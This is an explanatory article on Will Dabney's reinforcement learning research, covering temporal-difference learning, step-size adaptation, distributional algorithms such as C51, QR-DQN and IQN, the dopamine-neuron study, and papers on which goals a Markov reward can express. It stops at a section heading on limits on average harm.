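# Will Dabney on reward, the reward hypothesis and distributional reinforcement learning

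## Who is Will Dabney, and what does reinforcement learning mean by reward?

Will Dabney is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each step. Training pushes the agent to accumulate as much reward as possible. Dabney's papers, nearly all co-written, concern what an agent should predict about its future rewards, which goals a reward can express, and how the source of the training data changes what an agent learns.

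In the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney (2014) recalls writing a program at age twelve that played 20 questions and improved whenever it guessed wrong. Dabney earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics from the University of Oklahoma in 2007. Amy McGovern's undergraduate AI course there led to Dabney's first research project and to reinforcement learning. Dabney then moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst to work with Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Richard Sutton, and finished the PhD in 2014.

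Dabney then joined DeepMind. David Abel, a research scientist there and a frequent co-author, writes on his web page that he is on "the Agency team led by Will Dabney". The page is undated, but there seems to be no later report of a move. The bibliography ML Anthology lists 53 publications by Dabney from 2017 to 2025, all co-authored, and Dabney is first author on four. Their subjects include exploration, credit assignment (working out which past action earned a reward) and how neural networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on. Some recent titles are more philosophical, such as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), listed in another bibliography, *Will Dabney*.

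Dabney has written little about the purpose of this work. The dissertation's stated aim was learning algorithms that "just work", whatever the problem. Dabney has since called the research agenda a search for the critical path to human-level AI, and has expressed the belief that only a handful of great papers separate the field from it. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, a post about their study of dopamine neurons in mice, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) took their results as a sign that AI research is "on the right track", since the brain seemed to use an algorithm that AI researchers had already found useful. These remarks are about how to build capable systems. Dabney's written record consists of technical papers, and Dabney appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance in interviews or the press, though a recorded talk might contain one.

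### Agent, environment and return

Reinforcement learning divides experience into time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. A chess program, for instance, might receive a reward of 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, and others give each action a probability.

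The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. In Dabney's formulation it has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, action and next state
- transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s
- a probability distribution over starting states
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1

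"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This restriction makes the model tractable. Chess nearly meets it, since the board shows almost everything that matters. Poker does not, because a player cannot see the other hands, and earlier bets carry information that the latest card lacks. Researchers call such cases partially observable.

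An agent that cared only about the next reward would never sacrifice a piece to win a game. Its objective is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from some point on, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 3.5 when γ is 0.9 and about 9 when γ is 0.99.

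Both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so the return from a given state varies from one attempt to the next. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under a given policy. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Similarly, the action-value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

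An agent uses values to improve its policy. If it knows the action-values of its current policy, it can switch to the highest-valued action in every state, and the new policy will be at least as good as the old one. Alternating evaluation and improvement leads to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the values are exact. In large problems the agent can only estimate the values, so the guarantee is weaker. The policies end up in a region around the optimum whose width depends on the size of the estimation errors. Much of the field's effort therefore goes into predicting returns well.

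### Learning a value from errors

Suppose an agent pulls a lever and receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the episode then ends. The value of standing at the lever is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent does not know the odds, so it has to learn this value from the rewards it receives.

It starts with a prediction V of, say, 0. After each pull it computes the prediction error, r − V, and moves the prediction a fraction of the way towards the payout:

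V ← V + α(r − V)

The fraction α (alpha) is the step size. If α is 0.1, a first payout of 10 gives an error of 10 and raises the prediction from 0 to 1. If the next payout is 0, the error is −1 and the prediction falls to 0.9. Another payout of 10 gives an error of 9.1 and raises the prediction to 1.81. While the prediction is below 5, the positive errors are larger than the negative ones, so it tends to rise. At 5, the two possible errors are +5 and −5, which cancel on average, so the prediction no longer tends to rise or fall.

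Most problems last longer than one step, and waiting for the full return before learning anything would be slow. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. As Dabney and Kurth-Nelson explain it, the agent tries to predict only the immediate reward plus its own prediction at the next moment, and then corrects the old prediction when that moment comes. The prediction error becomes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

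Suppose a light that gives no reward comes on one step before the agent reaches the lever. Once the agent has learned that the lever is worth 5, the step from light to lever produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 (with γ at 0.9), and the light's value starts to rise towards 4.5. In a longer chain of events, value would keep spreading backwards in this way. Ivan Pavlov's dogs showed the same pattern when they salivated at a buzzer before any food arrived.

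### How far to move after each error

Dabney's first research was about how much depends on the step size. The table shows how different step sizes affect the lever example, starting from a prediction of 0.

| Step size α | Average prediction after 20 pulls | Long-run scatter around 5 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Larger steps speed up learning but make the prediction fluctuate more with each new payout. When α is above 2, the average error grows instead of shrinking. At 2.5, for example, each update overshoots so far that the average error changes sign and grows by half on every pull.

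One remedy is to shrink the step size over time. If α is 1 on the first pull, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the prediction is the running average of the payouts, and it settles at 5. This works well when the target is fixed, but in reinforcement learning the target moves because the returns change whenever the policy improves, and an agent whose steps have become tiny adjusts its predictions too slowly to follow.

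Researchers often pick the step size by trying several and keeping the best, which Dabney calls "guess and check" in his dissertation. His objection is partly about scientific method. A paper that reports only the best setting's performance hides how much work it took to find that setting and how badly the algorithm does without it.

Dabney and Barto had already worked on the problem in *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* (2012). They derived an upper bound on the step size that guarantees predictions will not diverge when the predictor is a weighted sum of input features. Using this bound as the step size beat existing methods in their tests and left nothing to tune. Dabney later developed two more algorithms that set their own step size. Both algorithms did at least as well as Sarsa(λ), a standard temporal-difference method, with an optimised step size. The dissertation's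 benchmark had 15 problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and scheduling HIV treatment.

*TIDBD* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, points out that the 2012 method has one step size for everything and can only lower it. Two further methods of Dabney's from 2014 could also raise the step size. According to *TIDBD*, they came closer than any other existing work to meeting its two criteria, but still fell short. One of the criteria was a separate step size for each input feature.

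A single step size also does not correct the direction of the update. Suppose a predictor multiplies a distance by an adjustable weight. If someone re-enters the distance in centimetres instead of metres, the task stays the same but the input becomes 100 times larger. With the same step size and the same error, the standard update then moves the prediction 10,000 times as far. If the predictor has several inputs, rescaling one of them this way also tilts the whole update towards that input.

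In *Natural Temporal Difference Learning*, Dabney and Thomas (2014) corrected for this by borrowing the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the quantity the learner is minimising. They proved that for small steps the corrected update changes the predictions in the same way under different representations. It also learned faster in their experiments. On the pole-balancing task, their version of Sarsa(λ) came close to the best possible policy within the first couple of episodes, while carefully tuned ordinary Sarsa(λ) had not caught up after 100.

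The computation required by the full method grows with the square of the number of parameters. This was already too much for their largest experiment, tic-tac-toe on images of handwritten letters with a network of 20 hidden units, so they used an approximation that needs less of it. The approximation starts more slowly because it has to estimate the correction before it can learn anything useful. It still learned faster than the uncorrected method, and by a wider margin than on the simpler tasks.

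### The reward hypothesis

In the examples so far, the reward came from a machine paying out or a game ending. But someone who wants an agent to do something useful has to choose the reward, which raises the question of whether a suitable one always exists. Richard Sutton's answer is the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose can usefully be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which Dabney co-authored, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* both date the claim to 2004. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took it up in 2017, and it also appears in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook.

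The claim is bolder than it may sound because it covers every goal, including ones that people would naturally describe as a balance of several aims or as a rule never to break. It also allows only one number per step and only one way to combine those numbers, which is to add them up and average over chance.

The hypothesis does not require the reward to match any quantity in the world, such as money. For example, the agent's owner might prefer a second machine that always pays exactly 5 coins to the first, risky one. If the reward is the number of coins, both machines have a value of 5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The owner can fix this by setting the reward to 0 for no coins, 7 for five coins and 10 for ten. The safe machine then has a value of 7, and the risky one still has a value of 5. A reward that fails to capture a goal is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis,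 since a better reward may exist. A counterexample would have to be a goal that no reward of the permitted kind can capture, and Dabney has co-authored two papers on whether such goals exist.

Bowling and colleagues show why the hypothesis matters by combining it with a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who described intelligence as the computational part of being able to achieve goals. If every goal amounts to maximising a reward, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a complete solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Both premises are open to dispute, and a complete solution would be very hard to reach. But the argument explains why researchers who study how to maximise reward in toy problems can see themselves as working on intelligence in general.

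In 2021 David Silver and colleagues went further with the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which says that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about where abilities such as perception and language come from, while Sutton's hypothesis is only about goals, so a person could accept Sutton's and doubt Silver's. Sutton's hypothesis also does not imply that the right reward is easy to find, or even that anyone could write down the reward for a particular goal.

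The reward hypothesis has been influential enough to worry some reinforcement learning researchers. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among three assumptions that have shaped the modern field. The other two are the habit of modelling environments more than agents, and the treatment of learning as finding a solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation. Abel and Harutyunyan have both written with Dabney about the limits of reward.

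The word "expected" in the hypothesis has consequences even for someone who accepts the rest of it. An agent that learns only values will predict 5 coins both for a machine that always pays 5 and for one that pays 5 on average but never exactly 5.

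## What is gained by predicting the whole distribution of returns?

An agent can tell these two machines apart if it predicts the return distribution, which is every possible return along with its probability. The steady machine's distribution puts all the probability on 5, while the lever's puts half on 0 and half on 10. Researchers had studied return distributions since the 1970s, but mostly for special purposes such as avoiding risk. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that an agent should learn the whole distribution even if it acts only on the mean. Marc Bellemare and Dabney contributed equally to the paper.

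Return distributions obey their own version of the Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′), in distribution

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and "in distribution" means that both sides have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. With γ again at 0.9, the return from the light that precedes the lever is 0 or 9 with equal probability. The ordinary Bellman equation gives only the mean, 4.5.

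The distribution describes randomness in the environment and the policy, not the agent's ignorance. An agent that has pulled the lever a million times still has a 50% chance of getting nothing on the next pull.

### When the predictions settle

Suppose an agent with a fixed policy starts with arbitrary guesses about the distributions of returns and repeatedly updates them with the distributional equation. To prove that the guesses approach the true distributions, Bellemare and colleagues needed a measure of the distance between two distributions. They used the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, turning "always 5" into "0 or 10 with equal probability" moves half the probability down by 5 and half up by 5, so the distance is 5.

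Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves this distance unchanged, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Each update therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, that error falls by more than 90% after 22 updates. This guarantee fails for several other common measures of distance.

When the agent is also improving its policy, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always returns 0 and a gamble returns +1 or −1 with equal odds. Both have a mean of 0, so either choice is optimal. If the agent breaks the tie by gambling whenever it currently predicts a guaranteed return of 0, and by playing safe otherwise, its prediction flips on every update and never converges.

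Small errors can also grow. If the gamble is slightly better, with a mean of 0.01, and the agent underestimates it by 0.02, the agent prefers the safe action. At the state before the choice, it then predicts a return of 0 with certainty, when the correct prediction is the gamble. The error in the predicted distribution has grown from 0.02 to 1, although the mean is off by only 0.01. The paper left open whether this instability matters in practice.

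### Three algorithms

The algorithms below all modify DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN's neural network outputs one number per action, the estimated mean return.

**C51** instead outputs, for each action, the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. After each step, the algorithm multiplies every atom of the best next action by the discount factor γ and adds the reward. The shifted atoms usually fall between the fixed ones, so a projection step splits each shifted atom's probability between the two nearest fixed atoms. For example, with a reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, the atom at 2.0 moves to 2.98, so 55% of its probability goes to the atom at 2.8 and 45% to the atom at 3.2. Training pushes the network's output towards the resulting distribution.

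The projection spreads probability out, so C51 tends to overestimate how variable returns are. It also requires knowing the range of returns in advance. Its training loss differs from the Wasserstein distance used in the convergence proof, because minimising that distance from sampled experience gives biased results. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018), which Dabney co-authored, later proved convergence for sample-based algorithms of this family using a different distance.

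**QR-DQN** turns the design around. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and let the network learn the returns. The network outputs 200 returns per action, each carrying a probability of 1/200. Each output estimates a quantile, which is the return that a given fraction of outcomes fall below. To learn the quantile at level τ (tau), the algorithm minimises

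loss = u × (τ − 1 if u < 0, or τ otherwise)

where u is the observed target minus the prediction. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction settles where 90% of returns lie below it. This method needs no preset range and no projection onto fixed atoms, and the authors proved that for a fixed policy its updates shrink a version of the Wasserstein distance.

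*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed list of quantiles with a quantile level τ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network, called IQN, takes τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level. Averaging the outputs over many draws gives an estimate of the mean return.

Drawing τ from only part of that range changes the agent's attitude to risk. If τ is always below 0.1, the agent averages over the worst tenth of outcomes. It then values the lever at 0 and the steady machine at 5, so it avoids the lever. Favouring high values of τ makes it seek risk. Such preferences depend on more than the mean return, which makes them a test case for the reward hypothesis.

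In two of six Atari games, *Asterix* and *Assault*, risk-averse policies clearly beat the risk-neutral policy, even though performance was measured by the ordinary average score. The more cautious of the two risk-averse policies did worse in two other games, and a risk-seeking policy did much worse than the neutral one in three. Dabney and colleagues suggested that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, but left the question open.

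Researchers compared these agents on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human baseline is 100%. The medians were:

| Agent | In the agent's own paper | In the IQN paper |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | 79% |
| C51 | 178% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 211% | 193% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 230% |
| IQN | 218% | 218% |

Rainbow, by Hessel, Modayil, Dabney and colleagues (2017), combines C51's 51 atoms with five other improvements to DQN. Without the distributional part, it learned as fast as the full agent for 40 million frames and then fell behind. Reported scores for the same agent differ by up to 18 points, so the order of the last three is uncertain, but the jump from DQN to C51 is much larger than 18 points. Later agents have far surpassed all of these scores.

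Researchers kept using the quantile methods after the records had been broken. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) credits QR-DQN with popularising quantile regression in the field, and agents built on it have steered stratospheric balloons and raced simulated cars. Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos also applied the idea to image generation in *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling* (2018).

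### Why it helps an agent that acts on the mean

Outside the risk experiments, all these agents chose the action with the highest mean return. If DQN estimated those means accurately, it would choose the same actions. The distributional agents must therefore be learning to estimate the means more accurately, or sooner.

Predicting the whole distribution may help a neural network learn more useful features. The network's inner layers turn the screen image into features that all its outputs share, and predicting 51 probabilities gives those layers more to learn from than predicting one number. Bellemare and colleagues offered this as one of several possible explanations. Another was that a distribution is a steadier target when the agent cannot see everything that matters. In *Pong*, for instance, the exact timing of the reward depends on hidden memory, and C51's prediction showed two peaks,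 which an average would have combined into one number.

Theory gives the representation account some indirect support. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) showed that C51-style updates learn the mean exactly if the atoms cover the full range of returns. Earlier work had found that, without a neural network, such updates often give the same means as ordinary temporal-difference learning. C51's advantage then has to come from its interaction with the network. But *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that C51's performance cannot be explained entirely by its loss being easier to minimise.

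An experiment with IQN showed that the benefit of predicting the whole distribution does not depend on making many predictions at once. Dabney and his coauthors expected that training on a single sampled quantile at a time would remove most of the benefit and bring the agent close to DQN. Learning did slow down, but the final score was still about three times DQN's. Better features could still explain the benefit, because the network saw different quantiles from one update to the next.

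Quantile methods have a second advantage that requires no neural network. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023), Rowland, Tang and colleagues, again including Dabney, stored predictions in a table with one entry per state. They compared ordinary temporal-difference learning with a version that learns 128 quantiles and averages them. They tested both methods in nine small environments with different amounts of chance in the rewards and transitions, and repeated every run 1,000 times.

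The quantile version estimated the mean more accurately in every environment with random transitions, even when the rewards were fixed, but ordinary learning was far better in the fully deterministic environment. This is because an ordinary update is proportional to the error, so one extreme reward can move the prediction far from the true mean. A quantile update depends only on whether the target was above or below the prediction, which limits the effect of such a reward. When there is no noise, the size of the error is useful information, which the quantile update ignores.

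The drawback is bias, because the average of a few quantiles is generally not the true mean. This bias shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, and 16 did about as well as 128 in the main tests. A variant that used the same limited updates but learned only the randomness of the next step generally did worse, which suggests that learning the full return distribution itself reduces noise.

The statistical advantage probably does not explain most of the Atari gains. Atari games are nearly deterministic, and ordinary learning did better on that kind of problem in the tabular experiments. Some randomness remains in Atari because the agent explores, sees only part of the game's state and keeps changing its policy. Still, better representations seem the likelier cause of the gains, and the statistical advantage should matter more in noisy problems.

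The quantile method was in use before its theory was well developed. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) proved that the method's predictions converge, under milder conditions than ordinary temporal-difference learning needs. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) examines how much data this takes, which was still an open question in 2023.

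### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

A small change to the ordinary update is enough to make different predictors learn different parts of a distribution. Take the lever that pays 0 or 10, and let one predictor weight positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones. Its prediction V stops drifting when the two pulls balance:

3 × (10 − V) = 1 × (V − 0), so V = 7.5

With the weights reversed, V = 2.5, and with equal weights it is 5, the mean. Predictors with different weights therefore range from pessimistic to optimistic. Statisticians call these values expectiles. The expectile level is the positive weight divided by the sum of both weights, so 7.5 is the 0.75 expectile.

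The quantile rule uses the same weights but ignores the size of the error. When the prediction is between 0 and 10, half the pulls raise it by three units and half lower it by one, so the prediction rises to 10. With the weights reversed, it falls to 0. Quantiles generalise the median as expectiles generalise the mean. An expectile changes whenever an outcome gets larger or smaller, while a quantile depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

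Rowland and colleagues found that an agent underestimates the spread of returns over many steps if it treats its expectiles as possible returns. For the lever, the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 expectiles are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the agent treats those three numbers as equally likely returns when it updates the state before the lever, that state's expectiles are 4, 5 and 6 (ignoring discounting). One step further back, they are 4.6, 5 and 5.4. The predicted spread soon vanishes, although the real returns are still 0 or 10. The agent can avoid this by finding a set of returns that has the learned expectiles and passing those back instead.

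This reflects a general limit. Rowland and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of statistics, the only finite sets an agent can learn exactly through Bellman updates are those equivalent to the mean and higher moments, such as the average squared return. Quantiles are not among these. For example, if a step can lead to either of two states, the median return from each state does not determine the overall median, which also depends on how the returns are spread around those two medians. The average error shrinks as the agent tracks more quantiles, but *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the problem as a limitation of IQN.

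### The test on dopamine neurons

Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. In the standard theory, all these neurons share one prediction, the mean. If the brain instead used predictors with different weights, some neurons would signal a negative error for a reward that produced a positive error in others.

Dabney and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2020) by reanalysing existing recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, in mice. Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and Matthew Botvinick contributed equally to the paper.

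In the first task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, the team estimated the reversal point, the amount at which its response switched from below its baseline firing rate to above. Some neurons switched between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest, whereas under the standard theory all should switch at about the same amount. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below.

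Noise could produce differences like these, so the team split the trials into random halves and estimated the reversal points separately in each half. The two sets of estimates were correlated (R = 0.58), which noise alone would not produce.

In the second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Ten of 31 neurons were significantly optimistic, meaning that their response to the 50% odour was closer to their response to the 90% odour than to the 10% one. Nine were significantly pessimistic, with the reverse pattern. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total. The team found the same mixture in neighbouring neurons that probably supply the predictions.

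Neurons could have different reversal points for many reasons. The distributional theory attributes the differences to how neurons scale positive and negative errors. It predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points, as with the 7.5 and 2.5 in the lever example. The data showed a strong correlation of this kind (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵).

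Finally, the team treated each neuron's reversal point as an expectile, with its level given by the neuron's asymmetry, and searched for the reward distribution that best fitted the whole set. The result reproduced several peaks of the distribution the mice had experienced. The same procedure did not recover the peaks from a simulation of standard temporal-difference learning. The asymmetry and decoding results seem to be the best evidence in the paper, since a rival theory would have to explain why the neurons' reversal points and asymmetries are related in this way.

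The main weakness is the small number of recorded neurons. Most mice had too few to analyse separately, and the decoding pooled neurons from all six. The researchers also recorded most neurons in different sessions, so neurons might look different because a mouse was more hopeful on one day than another.

Dabney and colleagues replied that in the mouse with the most recorded neurons in the first task, 6 of 16 fired above baseline at 5 microlitres and 5 fired below, and the link between asymmetry and reversal point held within that animal too. They also found that the mice's licking before a reward, a rough measure of what the mice expected, tracked changes in firing within a session but did not predict which neurons were optimistic. In the one case where the researchers had recorded several neurons at the same time, the neurons still differed.

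These answers make day-to-day mood an unlikely explanation, but they depend heavily on data from a few animals. Each trial also involved only a single reward, so the tasks could not show how the brain would keep expectiles from collapsing over many steps. The study also did not show that mice use the distribution when they make decisions.

### Later evidence from the brain

Botvinick, Dabney and colleagues discussed the result in a 2020 review in *Neuron*, as part of a broader argument that deep reinforcement learning offers neuroscience new hypotheses about learning and decision-making. Other groups have since looked for distributional codes elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller and colleagues, 2024) found that the theory explained the activity of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of macaques better than learning the mean alone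 did, extending the evidence to primates and beyond dopamine neurons.

Lowet and colleagues (2025) went further in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* by intervening in the circuit. They recorded from the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, while mice learned about rewards whose mean and variance the experimenters changed independently. Striatal neurons carried information about the variance. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganised this code but left the code for the mean intact. One of the two main types of striatal neuron mainly encoded the upper end of the reward distribution, and the other mainly encoded the lower end. The 2020 study had suggested that these two cell types might provide a second mechanism for distributional learning.

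Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards as well as in how they respond to reward size. They could decode a map of how much reward was likely to come and when from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' activity after a cue. The predicted times correlated with the mice's anticipatory behaviour, which is a first link between such a code and what the animals do.

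The distributional account does not explain all the diversity among dopamine neurons. In *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (2024), Lee and colleagues argued that running many copies of the standard circuit in parallel does not explain why different neurons respond to different aspects of a task, such as an animal's position. They proposed that each neuron computes its error from only some features of the situation. Both accounts could be true, since neurons might differ in what they respond to and in how optimistic they are. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues had proposed a more direct test of the distributional account, which was to stimulate only the optimistic neurons and see whether the animal comes to expect a different distribution of rewards.

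## Which goals can a reward express?

The distributional papers take the reward as given. Dabney's two co-written papers on the reward hypothesis deal with the earlier step of turning someone's goal into a reward.

### Alice, Bob and the task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses a task for a learning agent, Bob, and then writes a reward for that task, which Bob maximises. They limit Alice to Markov rewards, the standard kind in the field, which depend only on Bob's latest state, action and next state. Rewards that depend on the whole history are much harder to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

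If Alice only wants to make one particular policy optimal, the problem is easy. A reward of 1 whenever Bob does what the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise, is enough. But people often want to say more than that, so the paper considers three richer kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
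- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length (for example, "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty")

For each kind, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One small example is enough for all three.

Suppose there are two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and V₁₂ is its value. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22.

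Bob's actions do not affect his movements, so he makes the same discounted number of visits to each state whatever he does. Call these numbers L and R. The values are

V₁₂ = L × r(left, 1) + R × r(right, 2)

V₂₁ = L × r(left, 2) + R × r(right, 1)

V₁₁ = L × r(left, 1) + R × r(right, 1)

V₂₂ = L × r(left, 2) + R × r(right, 2)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, M, then V₁₁ and V₂₂ also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. Allowing the acceptable policies to differ in value does not help. If each had a higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, which is impossible because the two sides are equal.

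For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Whether "up" is correct in one square depends on what Bob does in the others, but a Markov reward scores each step separately.

Abel and colleagues also describe a simpler failure, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state Bob never reaches. Bob's experience is the same under both, so no reward can rank one above the other.

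### Finding a reward when there is one

The same paper gives a method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits. Alice can calculate the visits from the environment, which leaves only the rewards unknown. Each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is then a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If no positive margin is possible, the task has no Markov reward.

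The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, but the description can be very long. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. Alice also needs to know the transition probabilities.

To see how common the failures are, the team generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, so inexpressible tasks also arise outside specially built examples. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose their goals at random, so the results do not measure how often a real designer would run into an inexpressible task.

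A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose Alice wants Bob to press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room. In one building, button 1 keeps Bob where he is and button 2 moves him to the other room. If Bob does what Alice wants, he ends up staying in the left room, so Alice can reward being in the left room and penalise being in the right. In a second building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so Alice needs the opposite reward, and no single reward for being in a room works in both buildings.

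This example works only if rewards ignore actions, since Alice could otherwise reward Bob for pressing the correct button. Abel and colleagues proved the theorem only for rewards on states, though they suspect it holds more widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a related limit for rewards on states and actions. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known environment, Alice can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise them, but no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

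### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They thought it unsatisfying to define a goal by listing policies, because such a list already spells out what to do and leaves little for intelligence to add. The environment is not part of the goal and only determines which histories are possible. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its lottery over histories always ranks at least as high under the goal.

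The paper then gives five axioms that such preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to capture them. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The goal ranks any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good | One that treats justice and mercy as incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | One that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
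| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Maximum speed with a limit on average harm |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step | "Choose a different action from last time" |

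Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the average of some number u(h), the utility of history h. With utilities, the fifth axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where t is one step of experience and t·A means t followed by A. The Markov reward now takes only a few lines to derive. Let the empty history have utility 0, and define the reward r(t) as u(t), the utility of the step on its own. Replace A with any history h and B with the empty history. The equation becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), or

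u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, and applying it repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any preference that comes from such a sum satisfies all five axioms. The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers episodes and average reward as well as ordinary discounting.

If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, the change in utility at each step, u(h·t) − u(h), still works as a reward for it. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and removing that dependence requires the fifth axiom.

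In one of the 2021 counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. They produce the same histories, so a preference between them does not count as a goal. The task of choosing different actions in two states does count, but it breaks the fifth axiom, under which a shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. In this task, action 2 on the right is the better choice after action 1 on the left and the worse choice after action 2 on the left. Bowling and colleagues report that a 2022 follow-up by Abel, Dabney and others solved this case by adding information to the state.

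### Limits on average harm

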